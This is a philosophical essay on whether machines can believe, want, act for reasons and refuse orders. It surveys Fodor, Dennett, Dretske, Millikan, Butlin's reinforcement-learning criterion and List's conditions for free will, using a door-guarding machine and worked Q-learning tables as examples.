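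Schweizer thinks a computational theory should give up meaning altogether. The process in the table would run the same way if "unlawful" meant "purple", so the meaning has no effect on it. In 1987, Fodor answered a related puzzle from the philosopher Stephen Stich by distinguishing two levels. The laws of psychology concern what people believe and want, but the mechanisms that make those laws true operate on the form of symbols, just as the laws of any special science depend on mechanisms at a lower level. This seems right, but it helps only if something has already given the symbols their meaning.

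On Fodor's account, whether door (c) has beliefs depends on its internal structure. The three-state program from the beginning has none, because the state "order pending" has no parts that could combine with anything else. A program that worked through the six lines above would have the right structure for acting on a reason, but whether it had a reason would depend on what its symbols meant.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

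Dennett first set out his alternative in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's exact condition. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker or evolution designed it to, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance really is a believer, whatever is inside it.

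Dennett held that the intentional stance has to do better than the physical and design stances. That was his reply to sceptics who object that a lectern is perfectly predictable as something that wants to stay where it is, because with a lectern the intentional stance adds nothing. He was relaxed about which things qualified, and the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark* reports that he sometimes included a thermostat.

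The harder objection is that a useful way of predicting something need not describe anything in it. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) answers with an account of what makes a pattern real. We can always transmit a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot. If the picture shows a row of black bars with a few stray dots, we can send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots", which is much shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

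### The Game of Life

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is ON or OFF. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each tick of the clock, one rule applies to all the cells at once:

- If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are ON, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are ON, the cell is ON at the next tick.
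- Otherwise, it is OFF at the next tick.

Here is what happens to five cells in an arrangement called a glider, where O marks a cell that is ON:

```
Time 0     Time 1     Time 2     Time 3     Time 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
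```

At time 4 the original shape reappears one square down and one to the right. No cell has moved, since cells only switch on and off. But anyone who thinks of the glider as a moving object can predict, without counting any neighbours, that after 400 ticks it will be a hundred squares down and a hundred to the right. The prediction fails if something gets in the way, such as an eater, an arrangement of cells that destroys a glider in four ticks and then repairs itself.

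Mathematicians have proved that gliders, eaters and similar patterns in the Game of Life can form a universal computer, which could play chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that one that could also reproduce itself would take up about ten trillion cells. We could predict its next chess move by applying the game's rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. We could also assume it is trying to win and look for its best move, which would usually give us the right answer within minutes.

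The Game of Life suits Dennett's purpose because we know all of its physics, and it can contain a chess player even though none of its rules are about chess. An observer has to discover which streams of gliders stand for which moves, as Searle would insist. But once she has settled on a code, her predictions can turn out wrong, so she learns something about the grid when they succeed.

Dennett also denied that such patterns cause nothing. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the meaning passers-by give it predicts the size of the crowd far better than its colour or typeface does. He thought that anyone who finds such a difference and can test it by changing the sign has found a cause.

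### Where the two accounts disagree

Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and useful to opponents, but no line of the program contained such a rule. The habit came from many small features combined. Dennett concluded that a system can really have a belief without containing a sentence that matches it. Fodor would have to say that the program only behaves as though it had this belief, or that the belief is implicit in sentences it does have.

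People have many beliefs that they have never stored as sentences. The guard surely believes that the officer is not a walrus, but it would be odd if he had stored that sentence. Dennett's account has more trouble than Fodor's in settling which beliefs a person really has. Dennett allows that two observers might interpret the same woman differently, each predicting her well over the years and treating some of her actions as noise. They might disagree even about a momentous decision, and Dennett holds that there need be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her beliefs.

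Suppose one observer thinks the guard refuses out of respect for the law, and another thinks he refuses because he dislikes this officer. We normally assume that one of them is right. Dennett can say that they should look at what the guard does when a popular officer brings an unsigned order, or when this officer brings a signed one. Such tests would settle most cases, including Larry's trip to the barber. If some cases remained open after every test, common sense may not settle them either, since people are often unsure why they themselves refused something.

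On Dennett's account, the three-state door has no beliefs worth mentioning, because we can predict everything it will do from its short table. Suppose a more capable program checks doubtful signatures with the captain, notices when a visitor has borrowed someone else's pass, and locks the door again after somebody wedges it open. Predicting its behavior from its code would take days, but predicting it from the assumption that it wants to keep out anyone without a lawful order would take a moment. Dennett would say that the program does want this, and that it came to want it by degrees as its abilities grew.

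### Avoiding harm in a deterministic world

The Life world is completely deterministic, but Dennett argues that things in a deterministic world can still avoid other things. He told the American magazine Reason that determinism is different from inevitability. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, he said, and a deterministic world can contain plenty of avoiders, because evolution has been improving them for billions of years. Why Evolution Is True's *Did freedom evolve?* (2010) cites his example of someone who turns his head to keep a baseball from hitting him.

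When we say that a person dodged a ball, we mean that it would have hit him if he hadn't seen it coming. A statue that the ball happens to miss has not dodged it. This difference exists even in a deterministic world, so a person can dodge a ball even if it was already determined that the ball would miss him. In the same sense, a large enough arrangement of cells in Conway's Game of Life could avoid a glider by detecting its approach and shifting out of its path.

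Dennett's argument does not show that a system can resist. Resisting requires opposing a demand, and a crab that scuttles away from a falling stone avoids it without opposing one. The argument also leaves open whether the man could have done anything other than duck. List answers that question with a more strongly realist use of the intentional stance.

### People are made of mindless parts too

Fodor and Dennett agreed that a thinking thing can consist entirely of parts that don't think. Dennett suggested explaining a clever system by dividing it into a team of less clever homunculi, then dividing each of those into stupider ones, until the jobs are so simple that a switch could do them. If this works, the explanation doesn't assume the intelligence it is meant to explain. Haugeland observes that, on this hypothesis, people and intelligent computers are two examples of the same thing.

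This suggests an argument from parity. No neuron in the guard's head knows what an order is, and each fires according to chemistry. If having only mindless, mechanical parts ruled out agency, the guard would not be an agent. But he is an agent, so having only such parts does not rule out agency.

The argument removes an objection to machine agency but doesn't provide a case for it. A wardrobe also consists of parts that understand nothing, and nobody concludes from this that it acts. Searle could accept the argument and still deny that programs have minds as brains do, because he thought that brains were machines whose particular causal powers produce minds.

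Someone who is sure that mechanical parts exclude agency may conclude that people don't act either. *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a critical review, expresses the fear behind this reasoning, that without free choice human beings "only behave; they do not act". Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, accepts something close to that conclusion. He thinks most people suppose that humans and computers both make decisions but only humans have states that are about things. If thinking is computation, he argues, this is almost exactly backwards, because humans and computers both have such states and neither makes decisions.

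Dietrich's example is his own choice between working on the paper and watching football. As we ordinarily see it, he compares the two, finds that his duties outweigh his desire for fun, and then chooses by an act of will. A computational account replaces this with a branching instruction to work on the paper if duties outweigh the desire for fun, and otherwise to watch football. The next step follows automatically from the comparison, which leaves no role for an act of will. Dietrich concludes that "humans do not choose, they merely compute."

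Dietrich can also account for agonising over a decision. Suppose that each goal interferes with the comparison, so that duty's weight falls by two whenever it is ahead and rises by two whenever it is behind. If duty starts at six and fun at five, duty will alternate between four and six forever. Dietrich imagines an emergency procedure that steps in after a million rounds and, if all else fails, tosses a coin. He suggests that this might feel, from the inside, like struggling to make up one's mind.

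Dietrich's argument works against a will that intervenes after the reasons have been weighed, but the standard theory of action never included one. On that theory, a person decides when their beliefs and desires settle what they will do, and a branching instruction could be part of how they settle it. So a program could decide without having a separate power of decision, just as a stomach digests food through its acids, enzymes and muscles without having a separate power of digestion.

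Dietrich is also too quick to rule out acting against one's own ranking. He says that if he seems to rank his duties below fun but works on the paper anyway, he had not ranked them lower. By the same reasoning, someone who watches football instead of working cannot have ranked the work higher, yet people often do rank it higher and watch football anyway. A computational theory can allow for this by having one process rank the options and another drive behaviour, so that behaviour sometimes doesn't follow the ranking. The guard, for example, might judge that he ought to refuse but open the door out of fear.

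Dietrich admits that he isn't trying "to save some cherished notion of human agency", and he is right that a scientific theory has no duty to do so. But we have much better grounds for believing that people sometimes refuse things for reasons than for believing that refusing requires a will outside the causal order. So parity between humans and machines poses little threat to human agency, though we would still have to show that machines are organised in the right way.

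### Language agents

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini try to carry out that task for a kind of system that already exists, the language agent. A language agent combines a language model with files that record, in ordinary sentences, the system's observations, goals and plans. Their main examples are the characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each character writes its observations into a "memory stream". The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and uses them to write a plan for the day, which the character can revise as things happen.

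One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting every resident and asking what they would like to do at the party, and it worked their answers into its plans. It would be hard to explain what all those conversations had in common without mentioning the party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then ask what the main theories of belief and desire imply about such a system:

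| Theory | What having a belief or desire takes | Do language agents have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker, Marcus) | Tendencies to act and reason in suitable ways | Yes |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of it | Yes |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | An inner representation with the right content and effects | Yes |
| Common-sense functionalism (Lewis) | A state that fits everyday truisms about beliefs and desires | Yes |
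| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that science finds in human minds | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Suitable tendencies, including tendencies to conscious experience | Borderline, if they are not conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | A tendency to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | No desires, if they are not conscious |

Theories that oppose Fodor's and Dennett's accounts face several objections. A person can want to do her duty without expecting any pleasure from it, which counts against tying desire to pleasure. If intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious, which counts against requiring consciousness for belief. A familiar objection to psychofunctionalism is that it would deny beliefs to any creature that worked very differently from us.

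The favourable verdicts are less secure than the table suggests. On Fodor's theory, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find the case hard to resist, because the memory stream contains sentences that can be true or false and that affect what the agent does. They joke that its language of thought is English. But an English sentence can be true or false because English speakers use it to say things, even if it is on a piece of paper in a drawer. Nobody disputes that the agent's files have this derived kind of meaning. Whether they mean anything to the agent depends on the theory of content that Fodor struggled to provide.

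Dennett's test raises a different difficulty. Someone could predict what the party-planner will do by supposing that it wants a party, or by supposing that the model is continuing a story about a person who wants one. The predictions usually agree, but they would differ if a good story called for the party to fail. Nobody has shown that the first description always predicts better. Dennett could accept both patterns as real, and the character would then have a desire on one good interpretation but not on the other.

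### The charge that it is all "as if"

Many people will object that a machine that fits the pattern only behaves as if it wanted something. Haugeland distinguished two versions of this doubt. The first is a prediction that machines will never behave as though they understand, which he compared to doubting that anyone could make a drink from coal tar that tastes like wine. The second is that a machine that behaved this way still would not understand, just as a drink made from coal tar would not be wine however it tasted. He called this the hollow shell strategy, because the machine is supposed to lack some inner ingredient that behaviour cannot supply. In 1981 he thought the first version was more promising. Chatbots can now hold ordinary conversations about almost anything, so the doubt depends much more on the second.

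A machine might lack consciousness, original intentionality or the ability to care about anything. Haugeland answered that it would be very hard to deny a machine opinions of its own if it acted on them, defended them and changed them when the evidence went against it, none of which a book does. He said the same of caring, if a robot seemed disappointed or offended at the right moments. His answer about caring is less convincing now, because a program trained on human conversation can produce offended sentences when prompted, and we have learned not to read much into them. A robot that seemed offended in everything it did for years, even when this put it at a disadvantage, would be better evidence that it cared.

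Dennett replied by asking what the "as if" leaves out. Robert Nozick had suggested to him that an alien might predict everything we do from physics alone, with no need to think of us as believing anything. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains that Dennett answered that the alien would still miss something real. It could calculate the path of every molecule in the guard and the officer without noticing that the guard would also have refused the order if it had come by telephone, letter or messenger. These cases are alike because in each one the guard learns of an unlawful order, not because they share a physical feature.

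This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only physics is real, but a weaker one to someone who accepts the pattern and asks what produces it. Dietrich compares a device that multiplies 4 by 7 by adding up four sevens with one that looks up the answer in a table somebody filled in beforehand. Even if the two give the same answers to every question we try, Dietrich says that only the one that adds is multiplying. Likewise, one door might work out from the signature, the date and the law that an order is invalid, while another looks it up in a list of a million orders, each marked "open" or "stay shut". Dennett can point out that an order missing from the list will expose the difference. But if no such order ever arrives and the list is long enough, the intentional stance will work equally well for both doors, even though whoever wrote the list did all the judging for the second one.

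Fodor's account seems to handle this case better than Dennett's. Whether somebody acted for a reason depends on how the behaviour came about, as with Davidson's climber, and only the door that works things out contains anything like the steps from a reason to a refusal. Its word "unlawful" may still owe its meaning to the programmer who typed it, in which case the machine has the form of an objection without the content. For the machine to have both, the word would need to have acquired its role there through some connection with unlawful orders themselves.

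## Dretske's test and whether learning machines pass it

The American philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that a symbol gets its meaning from some connection with the world, but he also required the meaning to help explain what the machine does. A soprano who sings "Open the door" at the right pitch may shatter a glass, but the glass would break just the same if she sang nonsense. Dretske thought the symbols in an ordinary computer are like her words, because the machine would run the same way whatever they meant.

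Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, distinguishes what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do. A bookkeeper can add a column of figures with a calculator, but Dretske denies that the calculator adds. He says it shifts electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, and those numbers are irrelevant to the calculator. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), he had written that if computers can add, "then the barriers between mind and machine have been breached" (quoted in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*).

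This objection seems to apply to brains too, since neurons are just as mechanical. Dretske saw this difficulty. *It Is What You Think* quotes him describing a view common among materialists, that even if inner events have meanings, those meanings "won't help explain why they do what they do". So he had to show how meaning could make a difference in a brain before he could deny that it makes one in a computer.

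### What triggers a movement and what set it up

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished the events that trigger a movement from its structuring causes, which explain why those events produce that movement and not another. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the theory with a friend's garage door that opens on a warm afternoon. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closed a circuit, and the current started the motor. These events triggered the movement, but they don't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace or the doorbell. The structuring cause is the friend's reason for connecting them. Perhaps he found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps he did it as a joke. In a later article, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske used the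 example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

A neuroscientist might one day trace everything that triggered the guard's refusal, from the sound of the officer's voice to the muscles of the guard's hand. Dretske proposed that meaning helps to answer a separate question: why the guard's brain is organised so that hearing such an order leads him to refuse.

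Dretske started from indication, which is simpler than meaning. One state indicates another if it reliably occurs with it. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it also indicates a lot of rain that year. Unlike a belief, the ring cannot be wrong about the rain. According to Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske regarded this capacity to be wrong as essential to meaning. An indicator acquires the capacity when it gains the job of indicating one particular thing, because it can then do that job badly.

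To explain how a state could get such a job without anyone assigning it, Dretske mainly uses the example of a rat in a cage with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on.

1. From the beginning, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but it has no effect on the rat's paw.
2. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food appears.
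3. The food strengthens the link between that brain state and the pressing movement. After enough repetitions, the state reliably causes the rat to press.

If the state had indicated a noise in the corridor instead, pressing in that state would not have regularly brought the rat food, and the link would not have grown. So the fact that the state indicates the light helps to explain why it now moves the paw. For Dretske, the state acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a simple belief that the light is on. If a reflection from somebody's watch sets off the state, the rat has a false belief. On his account, the rat's desire for food is its tendency to form such links when food follows.

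The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates something, and it controls the furnace because of what it indicates. But it does so only because an engineer knew how the strip bends and wanted a warm house. The rat's learning didn't require anyone to know anything about its brain. So a system passes Dretske's test if one of its states came to control its behaviour through the system's own learning, because of what that state indicates. The three-state door program fails because a programmer decided what "order pending" would do.

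### Doubts about the rat as a model

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that the meaning arrives too late to explain the behavior. The rat's brain state acquires its function only when it comes to control the paw, so having that function cannot explain how it came to control the paw. It came to do so because it already indicated the light.

He seems to be right about the original link. Dretske could add that, in an animal that keeps learning, the link lasts only because the state continues to indicate the light. If it stopped, the rat's presses would mostly bring no food and the link would weaken. Even the weaker claim, that a relation between the state and the light explains the link, distinguishes the rat from the soprano, because no relation between her words and the world explains why her voice breaks the glass.

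Ludwig also points out that a single belief can cause many kinds of behaviour. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. The guard's belief that the order is unlawful might lead him to refuse it, report it or resign. The rat's state is linked to only one movement, and it isn't clear how that kind of reinforcement could produce a belief with such varied effects. Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's sketch fits what researchers know about conditioning in the nervous system quite well. They think it is useful for explaining animal behaviour but a poor model of human thought.

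Egan quotes Dretske, who wanted to know how content "gets its hands on the steering wheel", but she questions the demand that meaning should have effects. She argues that computational theories in psychology identify a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, one part of the brain may subtract the hand's position from the cup's. A sailor could use the same subtraction to find his course to buried treasure, so it isn't specifically about hands. This may correctly describe what the mechanism computes, but it doesn't answer Dretske's structuring question of why this subtraction came to guide this arm.

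### Millikan on what history selects

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, also bases meaning on history, but she gives natural selection a larger role. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped produce more hearts. A defective heart has this function even if it has never pumped properly. A signal gets its content from how its users have benefited from it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers take cover. Even if most slaps were false alarms, and so poor indicators of danger, a slap would still mean danger. This is because taking cover helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, and that benefit explains why beavers still slap and take cover.

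Dennett asked why Dretske insisted on learning, if evolution or design can also connect an inner state with behaviour because of what the state indicates. Dretske worried about cases such as the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant indicates the season and causes the change, but few people would say the plant acts on a belief about the date. A follower of Millikan can grant that the state has content and still deny that the plant acts, but must then find another way to distinguish agents from non-agents.

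Her view also allows the states of ordinary machines to have functions, because people select machines for what they do. Dennett's example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Some Panamanian coins have the same weight and diameter, so in the United States the machine makes a mistake when it accepts one. But if a drinks seller in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts these coins, accepting one is no longer a mistake. Dretske would say that the machine's state has no meaning apart from what its owners want. Dennett thought that the states of human beings get their meaning in much the same way, from what selected them.

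### A classifier and a game player

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) applies Dretske's test to machines that learn and finds it too easy to pass. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. During training, it receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and slightly adjusts the network's connections. After many pictures, some pattern of activity in the network occurs when the picture shows a panda, and this pattern causes the answer "panda". The pattern has this effect because it occurs with pandas. If it had occurred with teapots instead, training would have linked it to a different answer.

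AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, though it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything. Butlin compares it with a heart, which can perform its function well or badly without being an agent. Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning, and the abilities of artificial things don't. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. The argument doesn't fit AlexNet, whose makers didn't choose which pattern of activity would stand for pandas.

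Butlin's solution depends on the difference between two kinds of training. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for the last input, and the outputs have no effect on later inputs. Mislabelling a panda doesn't change which picture AlexNet gets next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, a number that measures how well the system has just done but doesn't specify what it should have done. The system's outputs also affect its later inputs.

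DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games at a human level, received the screen's pixels as input and the game score as reward. Sometimes a player can reach a scoring position only by making a move that scores nothing, so DQN had to learn to make some moves for the sake of what they led to.

### Learning the value of a step

DQN learned by a method called Q-learning. Q(*s*, *a*) is the system's estimate of how much reward it can expect in total, now and later, if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate:

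new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [R + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

R is the reward the system has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets measures how far the result differed from the old estimate, and the learning rate, α, determines how much of that difference the system corrects.

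Suppose that a visitor has shown a valid pass to a machine at the door. Opening the door brings a reward of 1 and ends the round, so there is no later value to add. With an initial estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first two corrections are:

0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

Now add an earlier step. When a visitor arrives, the machine can ask for a pass, which brings no reward, or send the visitor away, which brings a reward of 0.3 and ends the round. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that in its first three rounds the machine tries asking for the pass and then opening the door:

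| Rounds completed | Value of asking for a pass | Value of opening when the visitor shows one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

In the first round, asking leads to a situation where no action has any value yet. In the second, opening has a value of 0.5, and some of this passes back to asking: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. By the end of the third round, asking is worth more than the 0.3 the machine could get immediately by sending the visitor away, and the machine now asks for a pass because of what asking leads to.

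Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and holds that something is an agent if and only if it has learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. This excludes systems that learn only which of several slot machines pays best, since pulling one lever doesn't change what they face next. It also excludes a robot that moves efficiently through a maze using a route a programmer gave it.

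He uses the same condition to distinguish goals from functions. Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In a standard example from the philosophy of biology, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. AlexNet's connections do have functions, because training kept the ones that produced correct answers. DQN as a whole also has a goal, because we can explain its moves by what they contribute to its score over a full game.

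The condition may look too strict. Dretske also describes a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. Suppose the pellets arrived one at a time regardless of what the bird did. Its problem would then be much like choosing a slot machine, but it would be odd to deny that the bird acts when it eats a pellet. Butlin could reply that the bird uses the same kind of learning to find its way to food. The condition would then concern the learning process, and a system could meet it even on a task that doesn't need all of that process.

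By this standard, the machine at the door is a minimal agent, but the lock and the three-state program are not. The machine might keep the door shut when someone orders it to open the door, because opening it without seeing a pass has brought no reward. But this would not be refusing, since nothing in the machine represents the order as a demand.

### Searching ahead

Some learning systems also use what they have learned to predict the results of different actions. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that these systems can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

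His earlier paper describes one of them, R-Max, which keeps one table of the situations each action is likely to lead to and another of the rewards to expect. To choose an action, it examines every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one.

The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose that in the fourth round opening the door starts to bring a penalty of 1. The Q-learner asks for a pass and opens the door, and its value for opening falls from 0.875 to about −0.06. But its value for asking had risen to about 0.62 just before that, so it will ask the next visitor for a pass too, though asking no longer leads to a reward. A system that searches ahead, once it has recorded the penalty, will calculate that asking now leads at best to leaving the door shut for no reward. It will send the visitor away at once and collect 0.3. Psychologists find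 a similar difference between habits and goal-directed behaviour in animals. A rat that has learned that the food makes it ill may stop pressing the lever for it, even if no press has yet had a bad result.

A guard who is asked why he wants to see a pass may mention what he expects to happen when he asks for one. The searching system contains something that corresponds to this expectation, and it asks for the pass because of it. This also partly answers Ludwig's point about varied behaviour, since the same table entry can lead the system to ask on one day and not on another, depending on what else the tables contain. The search resembles Fodor's rule for getting from a desire and a belief to an action, except that the system has learned what its actions lead to by trying them.

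The searching system, R-Max, still has less than full agency. It can calculate which action will bring the most reward, but it can't evaluate whether the reward is worth pursuing, as the guard can when he asks himself whether keeping his job is a good enough reason to obey.

### Language models with two kinds of training

A large language model first learns from text much as AlexNet learns from pictures. It predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts it towards the correct word. Its predictions don't change the passage, so it cannot learn to choose a word for what that word will make possible later. Butlin therefore denies that models with only this training are agents. When people use such a model to write a long text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but its training never taught it to exploit this. A translation program that compares several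 complete sentences and chooses the most probable one doesn't qualify either, because it isn't choosing the sentence for its effect on later inputs.

Developers usually go on to train a language model by reinforcement. How Butlin's conditions apply to a model with both kinds of training has to be inferred, and the answer depends partly on what we count as a single output. InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from human judgements of its answers. If a whole answer is one output, the model receives a request, answers it and gets a score, and its answer doesn't affect the next request. This is like the slot machine problem, and the researchers who trained InstructGPT described it that way. But if each word is an output, the early words affect the later inputs and the score depends on the whole sequence, so the model may meet Butlin's condition.

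Counting word by word seems more reasonable when the model writes out its reasoning. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems and gives this puzzle as an example: Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? The worked answer starts with the statement that there are three girls in total. If training rewards only a correct final answer, writing that statement brings no reward in itself, but it makes the right answer more likely, just as asking for a pass made it possible to open the door for a reward.

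The argument is clearest for models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks on a computer. Such a model runs a command and uses the result to choose the next one, and it may be rewarded only when the task is complete. Its commands also change the files it must work with later. It seems to be an agent by Butlin's conditions, though not necessarily in everything it does. He says reinforcement learning systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of their outputs, and a language model gets most of its grammar and general knowledge from learning to predict text.

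A company may teach a model to refuse certain requests by training it on written examples, which is supervised learning, or by rewarding single answers that decline a request, which is like the slot machines if the whole answer is one output. In either case, the refusal would be a weaker candidate for action than a routine command in the middle of a programming task, unless the model had also learned to refuse because of what refusing leads to. The refusal might still pass Dretske's original test. If training linked some inner state to refusing because that state tends to occur with unlawful requests, then what the state indicates helps to explain the refusal. Only research inside the models could establish that they have such states.

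### Borrowed rewards and copied systems

DQN escapes Dretske's objection to the thermostat. The engineer decided what the thermostat's metal strip should do, but DQN's designers didn't decide which patterns of pixels should lead to which moves. To explain those links, we have to refer to what happened when DQN played. Its learning may still seem to only carry out its designers' wishes, since they decided that points would count as reward, but rats didn't choose to find food rewarding either. This doesn't settle whether the goal is DQN's own.

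Copying trained systems raises a harder objection for Dretske and Butlin. Suppose technicians load the settings of the machine at the door onto a second machine. The second machine asks for passes from its first morning, but it has never received a reward. If a system must do its own learning in order to act, the first machine acts and the second doesn't, even though they work in exactly the same way. Most chatbots would also fail this requirement, because they run as many copies of one trained model.

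It is more reasonable to let the copy inherit the first machine's history, because that history explains the copy's settings. Millikan's theory already works this way, since a newborn animal's heart has its function because of what its ancestors' hearts did. Butlin similarly holds that a system remains an agent after its developers have "frozen" it so that it can no longer learn, because its past learning still explains its outputs.

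But this makes it harder to exclude another case. Engineers could record every move of a system that learned by reinforcement, then use supervised learning to train a second system to make the same moves. Butlin denies that this imitator is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the consequences of its moves. Copying a file isn't sensitive to them either, and both the copy and the imitator behave as they do because the original system learned from consequences. He might answer that the copy keeps the original's estimates of value, while the imitator acquires only the moves that resulted from them. That is a good reason to treat the copy and the imitator differently, but it depends on what they contain now, not on how they came to contain it.

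Ludwig presses this point with an imaginary person who has existed for exactly five minutes. Ludwig thinks we would still explain what this person does by his reasons, though he has no past in which he could have learned anything. The best-known such case is Swampman, an exact replica of a living man, formed by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. He points out that theories based only on what is happening now have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

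That argument is strong when applied to simple systems, whose inner workings may look much alike whatever they learned to do. It is weaker for a system that searches ahead, because the search is happening now, and we can test it by altering an entry in the system's tables and seeing whether its choice changes. Butlin still denies agency to a planning program that got its tables from a programmer, even if it searches them in exactly the same way as one that learned them.

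Suppose a chance replica of the guard reads the order, notices the signature is missing and leaves the door locked. Dretske and Millikan would have to say that he isn't refusing, because nothing in his past has connected any of his thoughts with signatures or orders. This is consistent, but hard to believe of someone who would open the door as soon as the officer signed. We can assess trained machines without deciding about him, because the settings in every copy of a trained model come from a system that learned.

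## Choice and control in a deterministic program

A machine that has learned to ask visitors for a pass may have states that are about passes, and it may ask because of what asking leads to. Two objections to the idea that it acts would still apply. One is that a deterministic program can only ever do one thing next, so it never chooses. The other is that the voltages in its circuits are enough to produce everything it does, so its goals cause nothing.

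The philosopher Helen Steward presses the objection about choice. She thinks an agent who acts settles something that was open until then. Before the guard answers the officer, it is open whether the door will be unlocked at noon, and his answer settles it. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so the matter was settled before he was born. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward argues that determinism threatens agency itself, not just free will, which is the usual worry among philosophers troubled by determinism. Her reason is that even many animals have "two-way" powers, to do a thing or not to do it, that simpler substances lack. She concludes that the world is not deterministic. That might leave room for the guard to act, but it wouldn't obviously leave room for a program to act, since engineers work hard to make computers do the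 same thing every time.

Jaegwon Kim raised the objection about goals against theories of the human mind. Most functionalists hold that different brain states can realise the same intention, but that intentions supervene on physical states, meaning that two people cannot differ in their intentions without some physical difference between them. Suppose the guard's intention to refuse causes him to stay in his chair. The state of his neurons that realises this intention is also sufficient to keep him there. Kim's exclusion principle is that if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. On this principle, only the neural state causes the guard to stay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the leading objection to the view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical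 cause and a distinct mental one. The same argument applies to the program in door (c), with transistors in place of neurons.

### List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List has an answer to each objection, and together they support his claim that an AI system could have free will. On his account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
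- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its own intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

This is close to full agency, except that List doesn't ask whether the agent's goals are its own.

He thinks many AI systems are good candidates for intentional agency if beliefs are representations of how things are and desires are rankings of how they might be. One objection is that a language model is a bad candidate because its training only reduces its errors in predicting text. He cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that states which work as beliefs could arise as a by-product of this training, since an accurate map of the world helps with many tasks, such as working out how to get from Prague to Toronto. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether any model has such states.

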